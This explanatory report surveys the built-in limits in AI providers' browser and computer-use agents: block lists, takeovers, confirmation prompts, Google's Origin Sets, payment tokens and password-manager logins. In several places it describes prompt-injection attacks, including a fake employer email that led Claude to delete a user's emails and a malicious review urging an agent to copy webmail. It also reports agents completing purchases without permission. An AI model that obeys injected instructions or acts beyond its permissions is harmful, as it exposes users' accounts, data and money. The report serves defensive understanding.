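# Built-in restrictions in AI providers' own browser and computer-use agents

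## What are these agents, and where can a provider build in a limit?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task for its user, such as comparing flights or filling in a form. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, including desktop apps and files. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell such agents under the names of their chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are first-party products, meaning that the company that sells and runs the agent also trains the underlying model. That company writes the model's standing instructions, ships the software that moves the mouse and often owns the computer that the browser runs on.

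All three companies use this position to restrict what their agents do. A product limit is a restriction that the provider builds into the product. A contract term is a rule in the provider's terms or usage policy that the user or developer agrees to follow. The same rule can exist in both forms. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit certain harmful and illicit activities, and in July 2025 the company also blocked its new agent from navigating to some websites associated with them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The block stops the agent before it opens a page, while someone who breaks the policy may face consequences afterward.

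### The loop

An agent works in a cycle, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's context, the text and images the model uses to produce its next output. The model reasons about the next step, considering earlier screenshots and actions, and then outputs an action for a virtual mouse and keyboard.

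The model chooses the actions, and a separate program carries them out. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a loop in which the developer's program sends the model a task, the model returns a list of actions, and the program runs them in order and sends back a capture of the new screen. The loop repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use* describes a similar arrangement, in which code translates an abstract request from Claude, such as "move mouse", into a real operation on the machine. OpenAI also offers developers a version that doesn't need screenshots and instead reads the text of a page and works through the browser's controls and tabs.

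Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday. The model gets a screenshot of the restaurant's booking page and outputs a click on the date field. The software clicks, and the next screenshot shows a calendar. Some turns later, the model outputs a click on "Confirm booking". The restaurant has not received the booking yet. The software can carry out the click, drop it, pass it to another program for inspection or show it to the user. Most of the limits a provider can enforce by code apply at this point, after the model outputs an action and before the software carries it out.

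The loop is also vulnerable because everything on the page enters the model's context along with the user's request, and somebody may have written part of the page for the agent to read. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a page, email or file to try to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The instructions may be in invisible elements or metadata, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warned, so that a person looking at the same page sees nothing odd. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives the example of an agent that copies private information from the user's emails to a public website. The attacker doesn't need a password to do this, because the agent only has to read a page or message that contains the instructions.

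### Where the agent works, and what it can reach

The damage a bad action can do depends heavily on where the agent works. Some agents, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, use a remote browser on the provider's machines. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate computer with its own cookies and sessions, which does not use the open tabs, browsing history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. The agent therefore starts with almost no access to the user's accounts, but any account the user signs in to stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it, so the exposure grows with use. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as email during the same task, and the separate browser does not prevent this.

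An agent in the user's own browser can start with access to the user's signed-in accounts. As of August 2026, Google's auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome, could access the same sites as the user, including those where the user was already signed in. Claude in Chrome is an extension to the user's browser, and OpenAI has a Chrome extension that gives ChatGPT the user's existing profile and signed-in sessions. The user doesn't have to log in again, but a malicious instruction on a shopping page then reaches an agent that may be able to open the user's mail. Google says this is partly why it restricts auto browse to sites and actions relevant to the task.

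OpenAI also has a halfway arrangement. The ChatGPT desktop app contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its own browser state, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026).

Some agents can also work outside the browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and operate desktop apps. On a Mac, it needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, which let one program view the screen and control other programs. The agent can then reach things that have no web address, such as a spreadsheet or a folder of photographs, and a list of forbidden sites can't block access to them. ChatGPT has the broadest access under the setting that OpenAI's *Permission modes* calls full access, which lets it edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, all without the user's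 approval.

A single task can move from the user's own browser to a remote one. As of August 2026, Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, could work in the user's local Chrome and might continue in a remote browser if the user shut the laptop partway through. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the local browsing, but Gemini may then try to continue another way, including in the remote browser. To cancel the task itself, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box.

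### Four kinds of limit

A block list is a list of sites or site categories that the agent cannot open. The provider, an employer and the user may each keep one.

In a takeover, the agent hands the browser to the user, who does a step, usually logging in, and then hands it back.

In a confirmation prompt, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve a specific action before it happens. If the user approves, the agent carries out the action itself, unlike in a takeover. Watch mode similarly pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops watching.

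A disabled action is something that the product gives the agent no means to do, whatever the user permits.

Providers limit the same act in different ways. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to ask for confirmation before a purchase, while Google may have the user take over to finalise the transaction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, lists purchases among the things Claude in Chrome cannot do at all.

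### Where a limit can sit

Limits set through the model's training or instructions work only to the extent that the model behaves as its makers intended. Code enforces limits placed in the software that carries out actions, in a list on the provider's servers or in a settings menu, regardless of what the model outputs. A second model that checks the agent's actions combines both approaches, because the model judges the actions and code enforces its judgment.

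The deepest place to build in a limit is the model's training. OpenAI trained its July 2025 agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, and to ask before a purchase. A trained refusal is a learned tendency, so how often it holds can be measured. In OpenAI's own test, the agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, while a version of its predecessor had refused 98%. A newer product can therefore be worse at keeping an old limit even if nobody decided to relax it.

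Instructions are text that the provider places in the model's context, such as a policy on when to ask for confirmation. They are much easier to change than training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers found weaknesses in how the company's newest agents handled sensitive disclosures, OpenAI rewrote its confirmation policy and retested. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the view of Amazon's cloud division AWS and the security training body SANS that such instructions are suggestions, and that the real control is default-deny, a rule that refuses anything not expressly allowed. "Suggestions" is a little harsh on current models, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of whether a user could override higher-priority instructions, but in the remaining cases the instruction itself cannot stop the action.

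In an automatic action check, a model rather than the user approves or blocks each action before it runs, which gives the provider another chance to catch a mistake. OpenAI's version, auto-review, sends certain commands to a separate model when they would run outside a preset boundary. If that model judges a command unsafe, the system blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that the check in its agent, Grok Bot, considers what the user asked for in their own messages but does not count text from an email or a web page as a request. The reviewing model can still misjudge an action, and the code then enforces the wrong decision.

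A provider can set the strictest limits in the software that carries out an agent's actions. When OpenAI launched its agent in July 2025, it restricted network traffic from the agent's terminal, a window for typed commands, to requests that fetch images or certain datasets. The cloud browser's sign-in form sends the user's password directly to the remote browser. The model never receives the password, so no hidden instruction can make the model reveal it.

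A provider can check an address against a list on its servers, and can add a site to that list for every user at once. The list covers only what somebody thought to include. Settings work similarly, but users or administrators control them. Users of the cloud browser can allow or block individual sites. Anthropic lets administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans keep both allow lists and block lists, and OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* describes roles that let an administrator switch whole capabilities on or off.

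It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of limit is at work. A confirmation prompt looks the same whether code blocks every action of a certain type until the user approves it, or the model has learned to ask and happened to do so this time. Some refusals come from websites rather than the provider, since many sites block automated browsers.

### Fixed and adjustable limits

Users can relax some limits but not others. In November 2026, the cloud browser asked by default before it visited a new site, but a user could let ChatGPT vet addresses or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Neither choice removes the confirmation before a payment or another consequential action. In August 2026, Claude in Chrome could ask the user before each action, leave the review to an automatic check, or skip approvals. Anthropic's ban on purchases applies in all three modes.

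Whether a restriction is fixed depends on a person's role. In Claude in Chrome, an employer's block list overrides anything the employee permits, but the administrator who wrote the list can change it the same day.

A fixed limit can also depend on a model's judgement rather than on code. Anthropic's list of actions prohibited in every mode includes giving investment advice and "completing instructions from emails or web content". A programmer can't prevent either by removing a button, because a model has to recognise that a sentence is advice, or that a line in an email is an instruction rather than information the user wanted. In the mode that skips approvals, nothing automatically checks Claude's actions, so these two prohibitions probably depend only on training and instructions there. Conversely, a user can remove their own block on a single site in seconds, but while it is on, code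 can enforce it without relying on the model's judgement.

### From Operator to the products of late 2026

OpenAI announced Operator, its first browser agent, as a research preview on January 23, 2025. The *Operator System Card* describes many of the limits found in later agents: refusals of high-risk tasks, confirmation prompts before critical actions, and active monitoring for threats. In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read from connected apps such as Gmail. Because the new agent had wider access, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an injected instruction could not extract what was stored there. It also kept Operator's watch mode for sensitive settings such as a logged-in bank account.

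OpenAI now marks that launch post as outdated. Its current products include the cloud browser, which could not sign in to websites at launch, according to OpenAI's help page of July 2026. By August, users could sign in themselves through the secure form, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* described. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, which its *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works towards the user's goals across connected apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Dots reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

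Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans and inside Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Google offers Spark and the auto browse feature in Gemini in Chrome.

Watch mode was designed for a user at the screen, but the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, and a dot may start a task before the user asks. Providers have responded by having models do more of the checking, and by August 2026 the automatic check was the default when Claude in Chrome ran as a Cowork session. Google, by contrast, told auto browse users that month that monitoring the task themselves was their most important protection.

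## Which websites and apps is the agent kept away from?

Besides using a block list, providers may require the user's permission before the agent visits a site, or limit it to sites related to the task. Administrators on business plans can also add their own lists. These limits can apply before the agent reads anything on a page, which prevents hidden instructions on pages it never loads from influencing it and keeps it from leaking the contents of accounts it can't reach.

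### Blocking sites by category

Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company blocked Claude from some high-risk categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. It had reason to be cautious, because in its tests of 123 prompt injection cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without its new defences and 11.2% with them.

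Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for financial sites. Claude now asks for permission before opening one, but it still can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The guide doesn't explain the change. One likely reason is that the defences have improved. Anthropic now reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed in its internal tests, though this isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure because the set of attacks was different. Another likely reason is that banning all financial sites prevents a lot of harmless work, such as comparing savings rates. Anthropic has also loosened its rule on permanent deletions, which were once prohibited but now require Claude to ask first.

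Even when a user gives Claude permission to open a financial site, it may not make payments or trades there, and Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts at all. Claude could look up a past electricity payment, for example, but not make a new one. The permission therefore mostly affects what Claude can read. Anything visible in a tab it is using, including an account balance, becomes part of the conversation.

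On some sites, Claude needs the user's approval for every action. The user can allow a single action, always allow actions on that site, or decline. Even if the user chooses "always allow", Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. The user can withdraw the permission later in the extension's settings.

It is less clear whether the financial-site prompt still appears when a user chooses to skip all approvals. Anthropic's list of actions that Claude must ask about in every mode, such as changing permission settings, doesn't include opening a financial site.

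In July 2025, OpenAI blocked sites tied to illicit activities. That block is aimed more at misuse by the user, whereas Anthropic presents its blocked categories as a protection for the user. In its current guide to the cloud browser, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may restrict an action and doesn't mention a list of blocked sites. The same block may well apply there, but users can't look up which sites it covers.

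Google also keeps a list of sensitive sites, but uses it to trigger a confirmation prompt rather than a block. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explained that the agent needs the user's confirmation before it goes to certain sites, such as those involving banking transactions or personal medical information. The check is deterministic, meaning that ordinary code compares the address with the list and always gives the same answer for the same address, regardless of the page's wording.

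### What category lists get wrong

Anthropic says its blocklist probably doesn't include every site in the categories it blocks, and it asks users to report omissions by email. Any provider's list would have gaps, even if it were perfectly enforced, because new sites appear every day and piracy sites often move to new addresses.

Even a complete list of blocked categories would leave a larger gap, because the categories are based on what a site is about, and an attack can come from a site that nobody would think of blocking. In one of Anthropic's early tests, an email posing as a message from an employer asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene". Claude, which was processing the inbox, deleted the user's emails without asking. Blocking financial, adult and piracy sites would not have prevented this, since the user had sent Claude to the inbox on purpose. Anthropic's later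 defences stopped that particular attack by getting Claude to recognise the email as suspicious, and Claude still had access to the mailbox.

Sensitive information is just as hard to confine to a category. A bank statement may be attached to an email, and a diagnosis may appear in a shared document. If the agent can open the email, blocking the bank's site doesn't protect the statement.

Lists also block harmless pages. A bank's website usually has public pages about mortgage rates and branch hours as well as customer accounts, and blocking the whole site stops the agent from reading any of them. Whoever compiles the list also has to decide whether a budgeting forum counts as a financial site and a pharmacy as a medical one, and some users will disagree with any answer.

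Wrongly blocking a site does more harm than wrongly asking the user about it. If Google mistakenly puts a site on its sensitive list, the user only has to click once more, whereas if Anthropic mistakenly blocks a site, Claude can't do that part of the task at all. It therefore makes sense to block only categories that few people have a good reason to send an agent to, and to ask the user about categories such as banking, where many people do. Anthropic's change to its financial-site rule moved in this direction. But a prompt leaves the decision to the user, who may know less about the site than the provider does and may not read the prompt carefully.

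Anthropic also recommends using a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts, a precaution that doesn't depend on a list. If Claude then opens a bank's website by mistake, it can reach only the public pages and a login form. OpenAI's cloud browser offers similar protection at first, because it doesn't share sign-ins with the user's browser.

### Asking about each new site

ChatGPT's cloud browser can also ask for approval site by site rather than by category. The default setting is *Always ask*. The alternatives are *Auto approve*, in which ChatGPT checks each address and pauses only if it seems unsafe, and *Always allow*. A user's choice to allow or block an individual site overrides the general setting, so someone who has chosen *Always allow* can still block their bank's site.

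*Always ask* gives the user the most control but can become tedious. To compare prices at eight unfamiliar shops, the user may have to answer eight requests. *Auto approve* should remove most of these interruptions, but ChatGPT then judges a site by its web address, which reveals little about what strangers have posted there. For example, a malicious customer review on a well-known shop's website has the same domain name as the rest of the site.

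### Limiting the agent to the task

Google's more ambitious system, Agent Origin Sets, works out which sites a task needs and keeps the agent away from the rest. It builds on the same-origin policy, a protection that browsers already have. An origin is roughly one website, which the browser identifies by the protocol, domain name and port in its address. Under the policy, a page from one origin generally can't read data from another, so a shopping page can't read the webmail open in the next tab. Chrome strengthens this with Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes.

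An agent can undo this separation by reading the webmail and then typing what it found into the shopping page. Parker warned that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites could in effect bypass Site Isolation.

The design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from *read-only* origins but can't click or type on them. On *read-writable* origins, it can also click and type. A gating function decides whether an origin the agent proposes is relevant to the task. It doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Its decisions can still be wrong, and it makes some of them using a model related to the one that checks the agent's individual actions.

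Google illustrates its safeguards with an agent shopping for a white T-shirt. The agent finds one in an online shop but needs the manufacturer's website to check the sizes. The shop should go into the read-writable set, since the agent has to search, choose a size and click "Add to cart". The manufacturer's site only needs to be in the read-only set, which lets the agent look up the measurements but not fill in a form or post a comment.

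The shop's page also contains a banner ad, which it loads from an advertising company in an iframe (a frame that displays content from elsewhere). The advertising company is unrelated to the task and is in neither set, so Chrome leaves the ad out of what it sends to the model, although the user still sees it. The model therefore never receives any instructions hidden in the ad.

A customer review on the same page is harder to guard against. Suppose it contains an instruction to open the user's webmail and copy the latest message into a new review. The model receives the review because it is part of the shop's own page, and might follow the instruction. But the webmail isn't in either set, so before Chrome opens it, the gating function has to check whether webmail is relevant to buying a T-shirt, and should block it.

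The attacker could also try to extract information through a web address. The server receives the full address of any page the browser requests, so an agent could leak a phone number by adding it to the end of a link. Chrome uses a deterministic check to restrict the addresses the model generates to known, public ones. If a page tries to send the browser to a new origin, Chrome also checks whether the move is relevant.

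Origin Sets can't prevent harm on the sites the task needs. The malicious review could still lead the agent to put ten shirts in the cart, or to post something foolish under the user's name, because the agent may click and type throughout the shop. The protection also weakens as tasks get broader. If the user asks the agent to find an order confirmation in their webmail and then arrange a return with the shop, both sites are relevant, so the agent is allowed to carry private messages from the mailbox to the shop. Google's design restricts which sites can receive information, but it doesn't limit the agent to sharing only the messages the shop needs.

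When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. The manufacturer's site in the example therefore could not have been marked read-only. Berschadski (August 2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but did not say whether Google had added the read-only set.

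Anthropic has offered a simpler limit of this kind in the older version of Claude's side panel, where Claude can draw up a plan naming the websites it intends to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude has to ask again before using any other site. The user, rather than a gating function like Google's, approves the sites and can see the whole list before work starts. Anthropic has dropped the plan in the newer Cowork version, where users who choose manual approval answer requests as they arise.

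### Lists kept by employers

An employer usually knows which websites its staff need, so an allow list is practical. A site that the administrator forgets stays open to the agent under a block list but closed under an allow list, where an employee who needs it will probably complain. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends that organisations start with a restrictive allow list and expand it as they become comfortable with the extension's behaviour. An administrator's block list adds to the categories that Anthropic already blocks.

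The strictest default applies to organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The Claude in Chrome extension is off until an account owner turns it on. Even then, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy. Anthropic still recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data.

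These lists restrict Claude, but not necessarily the employee. The same list covers the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude's desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page loads under a banner saying the organisation has blocked the site. The employee can still read the page, but Claude's tools stop working on it.

An employee could presumably avoid the employer's list by signing in to the extension with a personal account. The administrator can close this gap with a Chrome policy, provided by Anthropic, that limits which organisation the extension works with. The lists apply to web addresses, so Claude may still be able to read information from a blocked site through a connected app, which the administrator has to restrict separately.

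Google applies an employee's existing permissions to their agent. According to Berschadski, the agent can't access or export data if the employee isn't authorised to do so. The paid Chrome Enterprise Premium service also inspects the data that agents move and can block transfers of sensitive information, such as financial records, to public AI models. Inspecting the data addresses a weakness of site lists, since a permitted site may hold both harmless and confidential material. It doesn't make the agent safer than the employee, though, because the agent starts with the same access, which for a finance director's agent includes whatever the director can see.

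### Permissions for desktop apps

Users of the ChatGPT desktop app can choose which apps the agent may operate. They can also review the list of always-allowed apps and remove any the agent no longer needs. OpenAI keeps separate settings for websites in Chrome and in the app's built-in browser, so users have to look in more than one place to check everything the agent can reach. OpenAI's guide doesn't name any desktop apps that are off limits by default.

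Claude's computer-use feature also asks for permission app by app. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from a security company that checked the product in September 2026, describes three levels of access and a user-managed list of blocked apps. Pressing the Esc key stops the agent. The guide also quotes Anthropic's warning that "Computer use has no sandbox between Claude and your applications." A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains any damage a program does. Without one, Claude works directly in the apps it has permission to use, with the user's real files.

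Permission for an app can cover far more than permission for a website. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to find playlists in Spotify, where a mistake is unlikely to do much harm. But a file manager gives access to documents from many other apps, and a mail app may contain years of correspondence from several accounts. The user sees a similar permission request in each case and has to work out how much the app can reach.

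### A permission system inside the browser

Most of the site limits above apply to one company's agent. In November 2026, Google engineers proposed a system in which the browser could restrict agents from any maker. It extends WebDriver BiDi, which the web standards body W3C defines as a mechanism for controlling browsers remotely (*WebDriver BiDi*, 2026).

Developers originally used this kind of remote control to test software automatically, for instance by having a program click through a website to find faults. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that the protocol assumes complete trust between the browser and the program controlling it. That trust is reasonable when developers run their own tests, but much riskier when the program is an AI agent reading pages written by strangers. Google says that many agents use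 low-level protocols or test settings that give them unrestricted access without user supervision.

The proposal adds a *restricted session*, in which an agent starts with only the default permissions and has to request any others. The browser keeps an access control list of the origins the agent may visit, the commands it may send, and the events (notices from the browser that something has happened) it may receive. These permissions can apply throughout the session or only in certain tabs. The browser could also mark the tabs that an AI is operating and let the user withdraw a permission, pause the session or stop the agent.

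The browser would enforce the list, so a prompt injection that took over the agent could not remove the restrictions. The agent's maker would not have to build the controls, and a user could in principle apply the same rules to agents from different companies. Google hopes that other browsers will adopt the system too, but it is an early proposal, and Google has not decided whether to include it in Chrome. The system could not restrict an agent that bypasses the protocol, for example by moving the mouse through the operating system.

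The Chinese news story *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (IT之家, 2026) gives an example from the proposal in which the user lets an agent look for products on a shopping site but forbids it to visit the separate payment site. The browser can enforce this easily because the two sites have different origins. Distinguishing between two buttons on the same page is much harder. As Europa Press notes, once an agent has permission to click on a page, the system can't tell an ordinary button from one that deletes information. The browser can register the click, but the website's own code determines what the click does, so the agent in the example could still press "delete" on the shopping site.

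## Which steps must the user do in person, and how are logins and payments handled?

An agent that a user lets onto a website can usually press any button there, including those that spend money or accept a contract. Providers therefore reserve some steps for the user, who takes over to complete them before the agent continues. Logging in is the most familiar of these steps, but by the end of 2026 users of all three companies' agents could approve a login instead of typing their credentials.

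### How a takeover works

An agent may hand over the browser because it has reached a step the provider reserves for the user, or because it is stuck. As of August 2026, Google's auto browse shows a notification at the top of Chrome when this happens. The user switches to the tab where Gemini is working, clicks "Take over task", does the step, and clicks "Resume" or "Give back task". The user can also take over at any time.

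ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote machine, so the user has no local tab to switch to. When ChatGPT needs the user to take over, it asks them to control the remote browser from a phone or computer. The user can also ask for a link to step in. Takeovers were unreliable at first. When MacStories tried them in August, the screen sometimes froze, and on some sites the login panel never appeared. A takeover did work on Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, where the reviewer had to solve a CAPTCHA.

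The sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser hides the username and password from the model, but OpenAI doesn't promise the same for text the user enters during a full takeover. Google doesn't say whether Gemini can still see the page while the user is in control.

An agent that ignores the page during the takeover will still view it afterwards. If the user types a card number and returns control before submitting the form, the next screenshot may well include it. It is safer to finish the step and leave any page that shows private details before clicking "Resume".

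### Steps that stay with the user

Gemini may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. Google doesn't say why it chose these steps, but each can commit the user to a payment or an agreement with another company. For example, someone booking dinner through a site they haven't used before might have to create an account and accept the site's terms themselves before Gemini can reserve the table.

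These handovers are not always reliable. Google also warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, or ask the user to take over a step it can normally do itself. Both mistakes suggest that a model decides, at least some of the time, whether the task has reached a step reserved for the user. That can be hard to judge, since the button that accepts a site's terms may be labeled only "Continue".

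OpenAI leaves fewer steps to the user. The cloud browser can make a booking or a payment after the user confirms it in chat. The rule is stricter for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), from the security news site Xcelcor, quotes OpenAI as saying that the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". Mistakes with either are hard to undo, because a bank can't always recover a transfer and whoever changes a password can lock the owner out of the account. With card purchases, by contrast, buyers often have a right to dispute the charge.

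In July 2025, OpenAI trained its agent to refuse bank transfers. The rule for dots may be looser in practice, because a dot can presumably find the invoice and the payee's details, leaving only the transfer to the user.

Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from entering sensitive data and bypassing CAPTCHAs. As of August 2026, its separate permissions guide also lists purchases as something Claude cannot do. Because Claude works in the user's own browser, the user can do these steps in the same window.

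Logging in is the easiest of these steps to reserve for the user, because the agent needs something that only the user has. Claude may misjudge whether data is sensitive, and Gemini may fail to detect that a click accepts a contract, but neither can type a password it has never received. A provider that withholds passwords and card numbers from the model doesn't have to rely on the model to stop. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI withheld both while steadily reducing the work the user had to do.

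### How the cloud browser gained logins

When OpenAI launched the cloud browser in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. It didn't accept credentials, use a password manager or complete payments. If a site required one of those steps, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could then return the page for the user to review. The browser could save cookies, but OpenAI didn't let it use them to sign in. It could check whether a nearby shop had an item in stock or ask businesses for quotes through public forms, but it couldn't open a customer account.

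OpenAI added the sign-in form on August 25, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. When ChatGPT reaches a supported login page, it pauses while a separate model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. The user can inspect the web address, a preview of the form, and the live page. The user then types the username and password, plus a security code if the site asks for one, and ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in account.

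The phishing check is necessary because the form hides the password from ChatGPT but not from the website that receives it. If a malicious page led the agent to a copy of a bank's login page, the form would send the password to the attacker. The user can catch this by checking the address, but people may trust a page that their own agent found.

The form also protects only what the user types into it. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI's protections don't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or puts in a document. Some users will be tempted to do this when the form doesn't work. MacStories could not get the sign-in feature to work in Safari on a Mac, though it worked on an iPhone for a site with a simple login.

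### Paying with a stand-in card number

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, lets an agent pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was first available through dots, to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US card.

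The user adds a card once. When a dot is ready to buy something, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a token only after the user approves. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the token as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token and the charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop receives the real number.

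The order of these steps makes the approval much harder to bypass than an ordinary confirmation prompt. A model that is supposed to get confirmation before it clicks "Pay" may skip the confirmation step. A dot using Wallet has no number to enter until the user approves the purchase, and a prompt injection can't supply the user's fingerprint. The user still has to notice problems such as an extra item in the cart, and the approval can't show whether an unfamiliar shop will send the goods.

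Wallet also can't protect purchases made outside it. Many people let shops store their card details, and an agent signed in to such a shop may be able to order with the stored card. The user then depends on the agent to ask for confirmation first.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. This record could help settle an argument over whether the user or the agent chose the wrong item. The card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective product.

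OpenAI plans to eventually stop requiring a separate approval for every purchase and let users "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, product categories or time periods (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). A user might then approve $150 of groceries a week in advance. Code could easily enforce the $150 limit, but the user would no longer see each order before the agent paid for it, so an injected instruction could make the agent spend the week's budget on the wrong things.

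For now, users must make some purchases themselves because the seller blocks agents. United Airlines announced in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. Other shops may block agents by accident because their fraud systems flag automated checkouts. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots, so they can tell a customer's agent from an unwanted program. Pogorelec notes that the tokens work with existing checkouts, but the fraud systems may still block the payment.

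### Approving a saved password

On December 2, OpenAI extended the same approach to passwords. A dot can now sign in to supported websites with a login the user has already saved, once the user approves. The login can come from ChatGPT Password Manager, the password manager on the user's phone, or a connected 1Password account. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI has not published a list of supported websites.

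1Password had built a similar system with Anthropic in July. Cohen and Culea (2026) announced it in *1Password for Claude*, writing that users had previously had to either give the agent their password or stop and do the task themselves. The new system lets the agent use a password without seeing it. In one of their examples, a user whose Audible credits are about to expire asks Claude to choose an audiobook from a wishlist. Claude finds the site, the user approves the login, and Claude redeems the credit, all without the user typing anything on Audible's site. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* that the company was offering a product for AI agents more generally.

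The version for Claude requires a Mac and 1Password's desktop app and browser extension. Before Claude can request a login, 1Password checks that the program asking is Anthropic's genuine app. The user then gets a prompt for each request and can approve the suggested login, choose a different one or refuse. Claude can attach a reason for the request, but 1Password treats that text as an untrusted claim that can't trigger the release of a password.

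A password is briefly present on the login page before the browser submits it, and a screenshot taken then could expose it. Claude therefore stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading. Claude can see which login it used, including the username or email address, but not the password or the one-time code.

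1Password fills in a login only on a website whose address matches the one saved with it. This protects against phishing better than a form where the user types the password. A convincing copy of a bank's page has a different address, so 1Password won't fill in the bank's password there, even if the copy fools both the user and the agent.

The extension also hides its own buttons and suggestions while an agent controls the tab. Otherwise, an agent could click a suggested login as a person would, without the separate approval. 1Password calls this protection Agentic Mode, and it is on even for people who haven't connected 1Password to Claude.

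Google Password Manager can similarly sign Gemini in to a site during auto browse, with the user's permission and without sharing the password with Gemini. The main difference from 1Password is how long the permission lasts. Google keeps a list of sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, and a site stays on the list until the user removes it. 1Password requires a new prompt for each new session with Claude, and the browser extension discards the approved login when the task ends, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

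Google's approach is more convenient for an account the user visits every day, such as a supermarket loyalty scheme. But if a malicious page later causes Gemini to open that account, the user may not get a login prompt that would alert them. 1Password's prompt gives the user another chance to notice the problem, unless they habitually approve every request.

Gemini Spark can use saved logins in the user's own Chrome, but in its remote browser the task stops at a login page until the user takes over. If the user shuts their laptop during a task, the task may therefore stay stopped for hours at a login page where their own Chrome could have filled in the password.

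1Password for Claude doesn't support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. It also can't fill in payment cards, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, although Engadget's *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* mentions future support for them.

### What stays open after the login

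Hiding the password from the model keeps it out of the stored conversation as well as out of reach of prompt injections. This matters most for people who reuse passwords, since a thief could try a stolen one on other sites. It also limits what the agent can do after logging in. Many websites ask for the current password before letting anyone change it, and a signed-in agent can't supply it without the user.

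However, an agent could do most of the possible harm in an account without the password. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie that identifies it as signed in, then accepts the cookie in place of the password on every later page. Notebookcheck argues that the cookie, rather than the password, exposes the user, because it is enough to enter the account without the second security check. The cloud browser keeps the cookie on a computer run by OpenAI, even after the user's laptop is off. MacStories' reviewer logged in to two sites on an iPhone and found that ChatGPT could then use both accounts from a Mac.

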